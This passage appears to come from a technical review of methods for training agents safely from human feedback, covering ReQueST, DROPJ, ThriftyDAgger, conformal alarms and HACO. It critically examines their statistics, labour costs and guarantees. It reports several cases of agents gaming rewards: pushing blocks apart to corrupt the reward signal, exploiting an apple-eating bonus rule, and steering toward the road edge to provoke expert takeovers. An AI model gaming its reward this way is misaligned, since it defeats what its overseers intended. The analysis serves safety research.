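The ReQueST agent ate about two of the three apples, and its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls. An agent that moved at random ate one apple on average and fell in about half its episodes.

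Contractors, not the agent, caused all the falls in ReQueST's training by mistakenly walking off the edge while recording. If the ordinary agent fell at least 900 times and ReQueST reduced falls at most twentyfold, the contractors fell at least about 45 times. They need not have been careless. The dynamics model required 15,000 trajectories, and falling in only 0.3% of them would result in about 45 falls.

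Rahtz and colleagues say they did not try very hard to prevent these mistakes, and they expect that more careful contractors could make almost none. People would certainly take more care beside a real cliff, but they could still make a mistake in any of the thousands of explorations the method needs.

Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained a fall, trained a new dynamics model on the rest, and had contractors sketch new clips from it. The resulting agent was about as safe as the original. It could learn to avoid falls without any recording of one because the sketches already gave the lowest score to being near the edge.

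The agent made very few safety errors in the 1,500 evaluation episodes run in each real arena. Even with no errors, that many episodes would rule out only failure rates above about 0.2% per episode, by the 3/n rule. The evidence is weaker still because the 1,500 episodes came from just three reward models, all trained on the same sketches. We therefore learn little about how much the agent's safety would vary if a different contractor had drawn the sketches.

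### When the agent can tamper with its reward

The dangerous-blocks version tests a subtler harm, in which the agent corrupts its own reward. The ordinary agent receives its reward through the distance between two red blocks, so pushing them apart gives it a high reward whether or not it eats any apples. Moving one block corrupts the reward only until the next step, but moving the other corrupts it for the rest of the episode. Any contact with a block counts as unsafe.

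The ordinary agent learned to push the blocks apart, which earned it a high reward, but it ate hardly any apples. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task, because its reward came from a model of the contractors' scores. Those scores were lowest near a block, so the agent gained nothing by moving the blocks.

The agent still touched the blocks more often than it fell off the cliff in the other version. The blocks were on the way to the apples, and the smaller arenas left little room to get past them, so the agent had to know exactly where they were, whereas it could avoid the cliff by keeping its distance.

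### The labour bill

The 20 contractors explored for eight hours each, or 160 person-hours in total. Sketching took another 10 hours, eight for the first 500 clips and two for the other 200. So 94% of the human time went into exploration to train the dynamics model, and only 6% into expert feedback for the reward model.

The 15,000 recorded trajectories last at most 15 seconds each, or about 63 hours in total, so well over half of the contractors' time produced no data that the model used. The figures for sketching are also rough, since 700 sketches at Rahtz and colleagues' estimate of about 90 seconds each would take 17.5 hours rather than 10.

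The total also excludes the researchers' own checks. Some contractors stood idle or walked in a straight line, so the team had to look through the recordings for poor coverage. To find bad sketches, they trained a small reward model and inspected the sketches it fitted worst, then corrected those and repeated the process. Rahtz and colleagues call the contractors' work extremely monotonous, and a delay in the interface gave some people mild motion sickness.

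The 160 hours might be worthwhile if one dynamics model served many tasks. However, Rahtz and colleagues trained a separate model for each of their six arenas, so their experiment does not show how many tasks one model could serve.

### Why sparse labels failed and more sketches stopped helping

Reddy and colleagues had used three simple labels, "good", "unsafe" and "neutral". When Rahtz and colleagues tried these on the apple task, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. The reward model had few successes to learn from, because only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed the agent eating an apple. The team suspects the optimiser also struggled, because a slightly better approach to an apple earns no reward until the agent reaches it. A sketch rewards every step towards the apple, even in clips where the agent never reaches it. Simple labels are much less of a handicap in Car Racing, where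 the car earns a "good" label whenever it drives onto a new patch of road.

Performance levelled off at about 250 sketches, roughly a third of the number collected. Rahtz and colleagues' study of failures suggests that the dynamics model was the bottleneck, though they do not establish the cause. Imagined apples flickered in and out of view, and long sequences sometimes became a jumble of colours. The predicted reward then fluctuated with the image, and contractors found it hard to judge distances consistently. More sketches of blurry images would do little to solve either problem.

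A hand-written rule caused further trouble. A reward for being near an apple would encourage the agent to stand beside it forever, so Rahtz and colleagues added a bonus of 100 for eating it. The reward model processed one frame at a time and could not detect eating, so the rule gave the bonus whenever the predicted reward rose high and then dropped suddenly, as it would when an apple disappeared. The agent sometimes got the bonus by repeatedly approaching an apple and turning sharply away. Human feedback should prevent this kind of reward hacking, but it arose from the bonus rule, the one part of the reward that no contractor had scored.

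### Assumptions about people, danger and the simulator

ReQueST requires people who can explore safely. Almost anyone can walk around a virtual arena, so 20 people could share the work. Rahtz and colleagues contrast this with flying a helicopter, which few people can do. Cautious exploration would not be enough for aerobatics, because the helicopter behaves differently during the manoeuvres and the pilot would have to demonstrate them.

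The danger also has to have a visible border, like the edge of a cliff, which people can approach without falling off. A robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor has no such margin, because the cup is safe until the gripper opens, and then it is too late to save it. Rahtz and colleagues suggest recording what happens when a robot drops plastic cups, in the hope that the dynamics model will generalise to porcelain.

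Experts must be able to recognise danger in a video. This is easy with a cliff, but Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems might tamper with their rewards in ways that people cannot detect. Even in the apple arena, contractors could miss danger. If a clip became too blurry to follow, the instructions told them to sketch zero, the score for an ordinary view with no apple, which was a false negative if the blur hid an edge.

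The most demanding assumption is that the simulator is accurate. In the dangerous-blocks version, the agent always started where it was likely to see the blocks immediately, because otherwise the dynamics model generated blocks in arbitrary places. Nobody can make every hazard on a real road visible from the start.

An accurate simulator would also let developers test an agent before releasing it. Rahtz and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was not good enough for this. The reward model's accuracy on held-out sketches also did not predict the agent's performance well, so they chose some training settings by testing agents in the real arena. They point out that this would not be possible in a real-world application. The training count includes only contractors' mistakes, so it would also omit any falls during those trials.

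### Driving inside the simulator

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) reduce the time people spend waiting for clips. When they ran ReQueST on Car Racing, each 50-step clip took more than three minutes to generate. Their best ReQueST model used 75 clips, so a person would have waited about four hours, on top of 102 minutes of labelling.

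The DROPJ method lets a person drive inside the learned simulator for five minutes, deliberately making mistakes as well as driving properly. The person then views pairs of clips from those drives and says whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which is better. Five hundred comparisons took 66 minutes.

Suppose the reward model gives the two clips total rewards R₁ and R₂. It predicts that the person prefers the first clip with probability

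1 / (1 + e^(R₂ − R₁)).

If only the first clip is safe, training pushes this probability towards 1. If both are safe and the person prefers the first, the target is only 0.75. A gap of about 1.1 between the two rewards gives 0.75, but no finite gap gives 1. Training therefore keeps widening the gap between safe and unsafe clips after it has stopped widening the gap between fast and slow ones. Kazantzidis and colleagues present this priority for safety as a theorem. Their proof covers how training pushes the reward model, but it puts no limit on how often the deployed car leaves the road.

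An ordinary agent spent about 50,000 steps on the grass while learning, whereas DROPJ's agent spent none because it trained entirely in the simulator. But the team trained that simulator on 600 games they had played themselves, and in some of these they drove unsafely on purpose to represent past failures. On a real road, the danger would have come from those games. If they lasted about 30 seconds each, as the simulated drives did, they also add about five hours to the 66 minutes of comparisons.

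After deployment, cars trained on comparisons with safety answers spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on plain comparisons, though they covered less track. When a second person repeated the labelling, the resulting car stayed off the grass in all 10 test drives. This is encouraging, but a car that goes onto the grass in one drive out of four could also complete 10 clean drives.

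The experiment also measured how much labelling error the method tolerates. Kazantzidis and colleagues corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe, and the car still avoided the grass almost completely. When they corrupted answers about pairs with an unsafe clip, the method still worked to some extent with up to 10% wrong, but failed beyond 15%. The two people disagreed on only about 2% of such pairs when both answered. Both skipped 172 of the 600 pairs, some because the simulator had produced nonsense and others because the clips were ambiguous. Skipping is better than guessing, but skipped pairs give the reward model no training data.

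Distribution shift remained a problem. The car coped when the team changed the colour of the road or the grass alone, but its performance dropped sharply when they changed both. The reward model had probably learned to favour staying on grey and avoiding green.

### Learned simulators for physical robots

Robotics researchers now train and test policies in learned video simulators. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) surveys this work, including a driving planner trained inside a learned model and a robot that practised skills in one and then used them in the real world without further tuning.

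Many of these systems have replaced the human judge with a model. In *WorldGym* (2025), a vision-language model watches the imagined video and decides whether the robot completed its task. *World-Gymnast* (2026) trains robot policies by reinforcement learning in a learned simulator, scores them there by the majority of five such verdicts, and then tests them on real robot arms. This saves a great deal of expert time, but a robot can complete a task unsafely, for example by knocking over a glass while closing a drawer.

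The apple agent learned to avoid falls without any recordings of falls, but that may not carry over to robots that handle objects. *WMPO* (2025) reports that a simulator trained only on expert demonstrations of a task could not simulate failures, so its developers added recordings of the robot's own attempts. *PiL-World* (2026) describes a simulator that learned from failed attempts by people operating the robot remotely, as well as from successes. Expert demonstrations rarely come close to failure, whereas the apple contractors had instructions to visit the edges. Simulators for robots that handle objects may therefore need recordings of failures on real hardware, preferably with objects that don't break easily.

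A simulator can also produce realistic video that is wrong about danger. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) cites a benchmark, MiraBench, in which realistic-looking predictions did not reflect changes that should have made the robot fail, or showed overly optimistic outcomes. An expert who judges such a video will approve an action that fails in reality, however carefully they label it.

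In *RoboWorld*, Jeon and Ye (2026) report a correlation of 0.989 between their simulator's scores and real-world evaluations, the best published agreement. A high correlation shows that a simulator ranks policies well, which helps in choosing between them. But a simulator that halved every policy's failure rate would correlate perfectly with real tests and still dangerously understate the risk. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), another survey, also finds the rankings valuable, although simulated and real success rates do not always match.

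Some of this work tests for safety directly. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) lets the robot's policy act in an imagined scene, whereas the earlier tests it describes ask a language model about the safety of a text, image or video. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) argues that simulated trials are safer than physical ones and quicker to reset. If a policy does something dangerous in simulation, developers can investigate before anyone gets hurt. A test that finds no dangerous behaviour is harder to interpret, especially if the policy was also trained in the same simulator. The policy may have learned to exploit an error in the simulator, and a test that contains the same error will not reveal this.

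In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) showed people a robot's behaviour, in simulation where necessary, and asked them to stop the robot when it became unsafe. An alarm goes off whenever the robot comes too close to a state where someone stopped it. They report that a backup controller based on this alarm made a quadcopter safer in 30 real flights across six navigation tasks. Even 30 flights without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 10%.

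The alarm is guaranteed to miss at most a chosen fraction ε of unsafe runs. This guarantee assumes that N earlier failures and the next one all come from the same distribution, so the next is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places when they are ranked by how unusual they are. Setting the alarm's threshold high enough up this ranking limits the chance of a miss. Under the standard form of this rule, ε cannot go below 1/(N + 1) unless the alarm sounds all the time. With 25 examples of failure, the lowest miss rate that can be guaranteed is about 4%, and guaranteeing 1% requires 99 examples.

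The guarantee holds only if the robot fails in the same kinds of situation as it did when people were watching. It does not hold if the simulator left out some of those situations, or if the robot's policy changes after the labelling. Feldman and colleagues change the policy when they add the backup controller, so the original guarantee does not automatically cover the remaining failures.

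## A robot that asks for help within a budget

An alarm like the one Feldman and colleagues built can call a person instead of switching to a backup controller. The person is free to do something else until the robot needs help. Most work on this idea comes from imitation learning, in which a robot copies an expert's actions rather than seeking reward.

### Why copying an expert is not enough

In behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, an expert demonstrates the task and a policy learns to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Good demonstrations contain few recoveries from mistakes, so a small error can grow: it takes the robot into a state the expert never recorded, where its next action is more likely to be wrong and to take it further from the demonstrated states.

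Suppose a policy makes a mistake in 1% of its steps in familiar states. It spends about one step in 100 off course if it recovers immediately, but an average of 37 of its first 100 steps if it never recovers. For an error rate ε and a task of T steps, the expected number of steps off course is about εT with immediate recovery and about εT²/2 without recovery, as long as εT is well below 1.

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, gives the policy examples of how to recover from mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) describes the procedure, which repeats three steps: the current policy runs, the expert labels every state it visited with the right action, and a new policy trains on these labels and all the earlier ones.

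The paper also proves that at least one of the policies will imitate the expert well on the states it visits itself, provided that the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task and that some single policy could imitate the expert well on all the states collected. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, cautions that such results depend on assumptions about the learning algorithm and do not guarantee performance with a finite amount of data.

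DAgger takes a lot of the expert's time because the expert labels every state. At ten decisions a second, an hour of driving needs 36,000 labels. DAgger can also be dangerous, because the learner may be driving while the expert only records what it should have done. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, add that people give worse labels when they are not fully in control, because the machine seems to respond late to what they do.

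### Who decides when to intervene

In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the expert watches the robot and takes over whenever they see fit. The policy learns from what the expert does while in control. Kelly and colleagues found that this worked better than DAgger or behaviour cloning on simulated and real driving tasks. However, the expert has to watch the robot all the time, even when it is doing well.

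In "robot-gated" methods, the robot decides when to ask the expert for help. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2016) introduced SafeDAgger, which trains a classifier to predict whether the policy's action would differ too much from the expert's. If so, the expert takes over. The classifier makes this prediction without consulting the expert, so the method needs fewer expert queries. The paper concludes that the policy can learn without any catastrophic experience, but that depends on the classifier catching every dangerous state.

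EnsembleDAgger adds a second safety check. *Sample Efficient Interactive End-to-End Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2020) describes this check as the variance among the actions that several models propose. A large variance suggests that the robot is somewhere the demonstrations didn't cover.

SafeDAgger can pass control back and forth many times, because a robot that has only just become "safe" soon crosses the threshold again. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) keeps the expert in control for longer. Once the expert is acting, the program can compare the expert's and robot's actions directly instead of predicting the difference, and it returns control only when the difference falls below a stricter threshold. Compared with SafeDAgger, this reduced the number of switches by an average of 60% in three simulated tasks and by 60% when a physical robot handled fabric.

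*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) trained a robot to decide when to ask for help much as a human decides when to step in.

### What an interruption costs

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, write the feedback cost of interventions as

B = C × (L + I).

Here C is the expected number of interventions in an episode and I is the average number of actions the expert takes in each. L is the delay from switching control to the expert and back, measured in units of the time one action takes.

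Suppose L is 20. A design with 4 interventions of 30 actions each comes to 4 × (20 + 30) = 200 units. A design with 10 interventions of 5 actions each comes to 10 × (20 + 5) = 250 units, even though the expert performs only 50 actions instead of 120. The design with shorter interventions has the lower total if L is below about 12. The better design therefore depends on what the expert was doing before the robot called, since someone already at the controls can respond faster than someone writing a report.

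The formula leaves out the time the expert spends watching the robot, so it suits robot-gated methods, where the expert can do other work between requests. It understates how much of the expert's time HG-DAgger requires.

### How ThriftyDAgger decides when to ask

ThriftyDAgger requests help in states that are novel or risky. To measure novelty, it trains five neural networks on different random samples of the expert's data. The networks should output similar actions in a familiar state, so the novelty score is the variance of their outputs, averaged over the components of the action, such as movement along each axis.

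Some familiar states also need help. A robot that feeds someone may often have brought a spoon close to a mouth, but the last few centimetres still leave little room for error. ThriftyDAgger therefore learns a function Q(s, a), which estimates the probability that the robot will eventually reach its goal if it takes action a in state s. The estimate discounts later success very slightly. The risk score is then

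Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a).

Hoque and colleagues prefer this to SafeDAgger's comparison of actions because the same difference between actions matters more in some places than others. A gripper can take many routes through empty space, but a small deviation may ruin its grasp of an object.

ThriftyDAgger has different rules for handing control over and taking it back:

- The robot hands control to the expert if the novelty score exceeds a threshold δ_h or the risk score exceeds a threshold β_h.
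- The expert hands control back when the squared difference between the robot's action and the expert's is below δ_r and the risk score is below β_r.

The user sets a budget α_h, the proportion of time steps at which the robot should request an intervention, and the program sets these four thresholds. With a budget of 1%, it sets δ_h so that 1% of the states the robot has visited have a higher novelty score, and sets β_h in the same way for risk. It sets β_r to the median risk, so the expert keeps control until the robot reaches a state that looks safer than half of those it has visited. δ_r is the average difference between the robot's and the expert's actions after training. The program recalculates all four thresholds between episodes.

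In ThriftyDAgger, "risk" means the chance of not finishing the task, so an accurate estimate of Q would give a low risk score to a robot that finishes the task unsafely. Anyone using ThriftyDAgger for safety would have to define success as finishing the task without causing harm, and the robot would then need enough data to predict when harm will occur.

### Peg insertion and cable routing

The main experiment used a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a ring and place it over a cylinder within 175 actions. Each interactive method started with 30 demonstrations and then trained for 10,000 further steps, with a 1% budget for ThriftyDAgger. The simulation paused while it waited for the expert's key-press. These were the results, excluding the expert's actions in the initial demonstrations:

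| Method | Interventions in training | Expert's actions in training | Failed training episodes | Successes without help | Successes with an expert on call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 25 of 73 | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 30 of 67 | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 0 of 83 | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 10 of 86 | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

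ThriftyDAgger produced the policy that performed best without human help. Behaviour cloning succeeded in only 24 of 100 trials, even with 45 demonstrations. Removing either the novelty test or the risk test from ThriftyDAgger reduced its successes to 49, so both tests seem to matter.

The 1% budget limits how often the robot asks for help, not how long the expert stays, so it is a poor guide to how much work the expert did. The expert was in control for 42% of the training steps. With L = 20, the formula gives a total expert workload of 5,833 units for ThriftyDAgger, 8,220 for SafeDAgger and 2,636 for LazyDAgger. The total for HG-DAgger is 4,185, but its expert also had to watch the other 8,295 steps. ThriftyDAgger takes less expert work than SafeDAgger only if L is above about 10, and it never takes less than LazyDAgger.

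Longer interventions also gave ThriftyDAgger more training data than its rivals, which may explain part of its lead. The extra data can't explain all the differences between methods, because the version without a novelty test also had more expert data than HG-DAgger and did worse. ThriftyDAgger's advantage over having a human watch the robot did not hold in a second simulated task, stacking blocks, where it succeeded without help in 52 of 100 trials and HG-DAgger in 56.

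For safety, the failed training episodes matter more than the final scores. With someone watching continuously, the robot completed all 83 episodes. With ThriftyDAgger, it failed in 10 of 86, even though it could have called the expert at any time. Those failures did no harm because the robot only ran out of time. If each one had broken a machine, they would be a serious drawback of not having someone watch continuously.

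Hoque and colleagues also tested ThriftyDAgger on a physical da Vinci surgical robot, which had to guide a cable around four pegs in a figure of eight. The robot saw only small camera images and started with 25 demonstrations. After 1,500 training steps, ThriftyDAgger completed the task without help in 12 of 15 trials, HG-DAgger in 10 and behaviour cloning in none. The difference between 12 and 10 could easily be due to chance. Training took 27 interventions with ThriftyDAgger and 31 with HG-DAgger.

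With an expert on call, both methods completed all 15 trials, using six interventions each. Fifteen successful trials rule out only failure rates above about 18%. A separate rule kept the gripper at least a centimetre from the centre of each peg, so the experiment did not test whether the robot would have asked for help before a collision.

### One person and three robots

The strongest reason to let robots ask for help is that one person can then supervise several. In a study with ten participants, each person supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task. When no robot needed help, participants played Concentration, a card-matching game. When a chime sounded, they had to stop and take control. With HG-DAgger, they had no time to play because they had to watch all three robots.

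Participants found an average of 33.0 pairs with ThriftyDAgger, 58% more than the 20.9 they found with LazyDAgger, the next best method. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger, 80% more than the 5.1 they completed with either LazyDAgger or HG-DAgger. ThriftyDAgger also needed the fewest interventions, 7.9 per session compared with 22.1 for SafeDAgger. Participants found SafeDAgger frustrating because it kept interrupting them, often in states very similar to ones they had just dealt with.

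Even with ThriftyDAgger, participants spent 365 of about 626 seconds operating a robot. That leaves much less free time than you might expect from a 1% budget, and adding more robots would soon use it up.

When two robots needed help at once, one had to wait in a queue. A robot arm can stop and hold a ring, but a car at motorway speed has no equally simple way to wait. For such a machine, L measures danger as well as inconvenience. The machine must either ask early enough for someone to finish helping another machine, understand the situation and act, or be able to reach a safe state by itself.

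### A limit on asking is not a limit on failing

ThriftyDAgger keeps the robot's requests for help within a budget by comparing each state with others the robot has visited. Suppose a robot visits 10,000 states and a test flags the riskiest 1%, or 100 states. If only 20 states are dangerous, at least 80 of the requests are unnecessary. If 500 are dangerous, the robot doesn't ask for help in at least 400 of them, even if the test ranks every state perfectly. The threshold can't distinguish these two situations, so limiting failures in the worst case requires a different kind of analysis.

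Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025) encountered a related problem in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*. Their method, CRSAIL, requests a label when a state is farther than a threshold distance from those the expert has already labelled. When they recalculated the threshold during training, the robot kept asking at about the same rate, even as it learned. They therefore set the threshold once, at the start, so that requests became rarer as the labelled data grew.

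In simulated robot tasks, CRSAIL needed up to 96% fewer queries than DAgger while matching or exceeding the expert's reward. But its setting still controls how often it asks. Firouzkouhi and colleagues acknowledge that even this rate is not strictly guaranteed, because the policy changes during training and successive states resemble each other. CRSAIL also waits until an episode is over before asking, which spares the expert sudden interruptions but means that asking can't prevent an accident during the episode.

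A robot can also make a mistake without asking for help, and then even a perfect expert can't correct it. ThriftyDAgger's five networks all learn from the same expert's data, so they may all predict the same bad action. The risk estimate may miss the mistake too, since it learns from the same robot's limited experience. In the ring task, the version without a novelty test failed in 8 of 20 trials with an expert on call, and it made only 12 requests across all 20. LazyDAgger failed in 9 of its 20.

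Disagreement among the networks can also cause unnecessary requests for help. If a ring's handle can point left or right, some networks may choose left and others right, although both are fine. Firouzkouhi and colleagues point out that collecting more data doesn't remove this kind of disagreement.

### Calibrating requests to an error rate

Limiting failures requires examples of failure, or at least of the decisions that would lead to it. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) calibrates an alarm using only successful runs. Under the usual assumptions, this guarantees that false alarms stay below a chosen rate, but it does not limit how many failures the alarm misses.

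Because Feldman and colleagues calibrated their alarm on failures, they can limit the fraction of failures it misses. If a robot becomes unsafe in a fraction β of runs and the alarm misses at most a fraction ε of those, then at most εβ of all runs become unsafe without a warning, though a warning helps only if there is time to act on it. Their simulated quadcopter crashed in 52% of runs before they modified it, so with a miss rate of 10%, it would crash without a warning in at most 5.2% of runs.

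In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) calibrate a robot arm's choice between acting and asking for help. The robot generates ten possible sequences of actions. A dynamics model predicts the result of each, and a vision-language model, which processes images and text, describes the results in words. The vision-language model then assigns a probability to each description according to how well it fits the user's instruction, and another to "none of these".

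The robot keeps every option whose probability is above a calibrated threshold. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the user a question, such as which bin the cup belongs in. If only "none of these" remains, it asks a person to take the controls, and a small additional policy learns from the correction.

To set the threshold, the team labelled the correct options in 80 example tasks and scored each task by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct option at any stage. For a target error rate of 15%, they ranked the tasks from highest to lowest score and set the threshold at the 69th score. By the same ranking argument that Feldman and colleagues use for their alarm, there is at least an 85% chance that the robot will keep every correct option throughout a new task from the same distribution. In those cases, if only one option remains, it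 must be correct.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- New tasks and instructions come from the same distribution as the calibration examples.
- The dynamics model predicts what will really happen, and the descriptions of its predictions are accurate and complete.
- The person answers correctly. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), which used the same statistical method for robots that plan with a language model, states this condition for its own guarantee.

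The guarantee is also an average over all tasks, so the robot may make more errors on some kinds of instruction than on others. Learning from corrections changes the policy, so Yuan and colleagues recalibrate it afterwards.

Calibration helped on a real robot arm that had to put a cup in one of two bins. With ambiguous instructions, an uncalibrated version carried out an action that failed in 8 of 20 trials. The calibrated robot did so in 2 of 20 and asked for physical help in 5 others. After learning from people's corrections, it succeeded in 34 of 40 trials overall, matching the 85% target. In the other six, it carried out a wrong action without asking for physical help. Four of those six involved ambiguous instructions, up from two before the extra training, but the numbers are too small to show that training made the robot overconfident.

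A 15% error rate may be acceptable for sorting cups, but not where one error can injure someone. The test instructions also came from the same list as the calibration instructions, so the first assumption was easy to satisfy. In a harder task, inserting a block into a hole, the success rate fell slightly below the target. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the dynamics model, which did not predict precise contact between objects well.

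The robot needed less physical help than robots trained with the other methods. In the cup task, people intervened in 6% of steps, compared with 10% for HG-DAgger and 16% for EnsembleDAgger. But a question counted as only one step of intervention. Under ThriftyDAgger's formula, with L = 20, even a question that takes one step to answer counts as 21 units if the person has to stop doing something else.

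Calibration also depends on the examples used for it. In one simulated test, Feldman and colleagues changed how often their quadcopter approached obstacles from each side of a room. The alarm's miss rate stayed near its 5% target as long as the labelled failures included crashes on both sides. When the labelled failures included no crashes from one side, the miss rate rose sharply as crashes on that side became more common.

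*SAFECAST* (2026) tries to prepare for such changes by adding examples of the disturbances a robot is likely to meet. This improved failure detection in simulation and on real robot arms, but it did not restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary changes. A robot may still not ask for help with a disturbance that nobody anticipated.

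## A human co-driver training a simulated car

Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO) returns to the setup used in HG-DAgger, where an expert watches all the time and takes over at will. It is designed to learn enough from each takeover that the expert has to watch for less than an hour.

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, tested HACO in MetaDrive, a driving simulator that generates random roads with traffic and obstacles. The expert sits at a steering wheel, presses a paddle to take control, and drives until the danger has passed. The agent learns only from when the expert takes over and what the expert then does. It receives no reward or crash signal from the simulator.

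HACO grew out of Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO), in which a previously trained driving program, the guardian, stood in for the person. In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021), the guardian took over whenever it would have been very unlikely to choose the agent's action itself. The trained agent completed 85% of test drives, close to the guardian's 86%. Guardians that completed only 60% or 30% of drives led to more crashes in training and worse agents. A program doesn't get tired, but this approach requires a good automatic driver before training starts, and having one reduces the need to train another. In a small trial with a human guardian and a single map, the agent reached 90% success after 15,000 steps.

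### What the agent learns from a takeover

HACO trains the policy π to make this sum as large as possible on average:

Q(s, a) + H(π) − Q_int(s, a).

Q is a proxy value, a learned score that stands in for the missing reward. At each takeover, training raises the score of the expert's action and lowers the score of the agent's action that it replaced. Training also passes scores from later states back to earlier actions, so an action scores higher if it leads to a state where good actions are available. HACO's agent can therefore learn from an action's later consequences, whereas HG-DAgger only copies what the expert did at each step.

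H(π) is the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its choices are. Including it encourages the agent to try different actions while the expert lets it drive. HACO therefore treats the absence of a takeover as permission, even if the expert wasn't watching.

Q_int predicts the penalties the agent will receive for future takeovers. Without this term, the agent learned to make the expert take over. It drove straight toward the edge of the road, because a takeover leads to highly valued actions, and it completed none of its test drives without the expert. EGPO's agent did the same when Peng and colleagues removed the limit on takeovers.

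A fixed penalty for each takeover caused the opposite problem: the agent stayed at its starting point and never moved. Li and colleagues attribute this to slow human reactions. By the time the expert takes over, the agent may already be correcting its mistake, and then it receives a penalty for the correction. They therefore made the penalty depend on how much the two drivers disagreed:

1 − cos θ.

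Each action is a pair of numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration, and θ is the angle between the agent's pair and the expert's. The penalty is 0 if the pairs point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions, and it applies only at the first step of a takeover. It doesn't depend on the size of either action. If the agent brakes gently in a straight line and the expert brakes as hard as possible, the penalty is zero, even though braking gently could lead to a collision. The proxy value still favours the expert's action in that case.

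Li and colleagues also compared two styles of supervision. The agent completed 83% of its test drives when the expert's takeovers were short and frequent, but 40% when they were long and rare. Frequent takeovers are practical here because HACO's expert is already watching the road.

### Fifty minutes at the wheel

HACO's training took 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes. The expert drove for an average of 8,316 steps, about 14 minutes, and watched for the rest. One person took part in each experiment. Li and colleagues ran HACO three times but tested the other human-supervised methods only once each, because human time was scarce. Training used 50 road scenes and testing used 50 others. A violation is a collision with a vehicle or an obstacle.

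| Method | Training steps | Violations in training | Violations per test drive | Test drives completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | – | – | 0.16 | 98% |
| SAC with a penalty for collisions | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 0.73 | 82% |
| SAC with a limit on safety cost | 1,000,000 | 1,840 | 0.72 | 73% |
| Behaviour cloning | 36,000 | – | 1.00 | 1% |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 2.38 | 4% |
| IWR | 50,000 | 77 | 3.39 | 64% |
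| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 0.79 | 83% |

SAC is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns by trial and error. IWR (Intervention Weighted Regression) copies the expert, as HG-DAgger does, but gives extra weight to takeovers. IWR and HG-DAgger both started from 30,000 steps of demonstrations.

The comparison with behaviour cloning is the clearest evidence that takeovers are a good use of an expert's time. A car trained with 50 minutes of supervision usually reached its destination, while one trained by behaviour cloning on an hour of expert demonstrations almost never did.

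HACO had about 90 times fewer violations in training than SAC with a collision penalty, but SAC trained for 33 times as many steps. Per 1,000 steps, HACO had 1.0 violations and SAC had 2.8, so most of the difference came from HACO training for fewer steps. The per-step comparison slightly understates HACO's advantage, because HACO was a beginner for all of its steps, while SAC's million steps include long periods of more competent driving.

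After training, HACO's agent had 0.79 violations per test drive, about as many as SAC's agents and five times as many as the human. It also drove cautiously and often gave way at junctions. Li and colleagues attributed this caution to the experts, who usually slowed the car down to get it out of trouble.

In CARLA, another driving simulator, HACO trained for 8,000 steps, or about ten minutes, and then drove in a town it had not trained in. It completed 35% of its drives, the same share as an ordinary agent trained for 500,000 steps, but HACO committed about a seventh as many violations.

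### What the training-risk theorem guarantees

Li and colleagues also offer a proof that the expert limits the risk during training. Let V be the expected number of unsafe steps while the expert and the agent share control, counted so that a step t steps in the future has weight γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. The theorem states that

V ≤ [1 / (1 − γ)] × [ε + κ + γε²K′ / (1 − γ)].

The other three quantities describe the expert:

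- ε is the expert's action error. In every state, the probability that the expert's own action is unsafe is at most ε.
- κ is the missed-intervention rate. In every state, it limits how many of the agent's possible unsafe actions the expert would let through.
- K′ is the expert's tolerance. Because an action is a pair of numbers, a set of actions has an area, and K′ is the area of the actions the expert allows in the state where that area is largest.

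V is a weighted count of unsafe steps and can exceed 1, although Li and colleagues call it a cumulative probability. HACO used γ = 0.99, so V would be 1 / (1 − γ) = 100 if every step were unsafe, and any bound above 100 is uninformative.

The theorem appears to contain a mistake. The second-to-last line of the proof has ε where the final line has ε², and nothing in the proof justifies the change. EGPO's earlier bound has only a single ε:

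V ≤ [ε / (1 − γ)] × [1 + 1/η + γK′ / (1 − γ)],

where η is the guardian's threshold for accepting an action. Some examples show how much the square matters:

| Expert | ε | κ | K′ | HACO bound as published | HACO bound with a single ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive and strict | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.21 | 10.1 |
| More permissive | 0.001 | 0.001 | 2 | 0.22 | 20.0 |
| Less attentive | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.11 | 11.0 |

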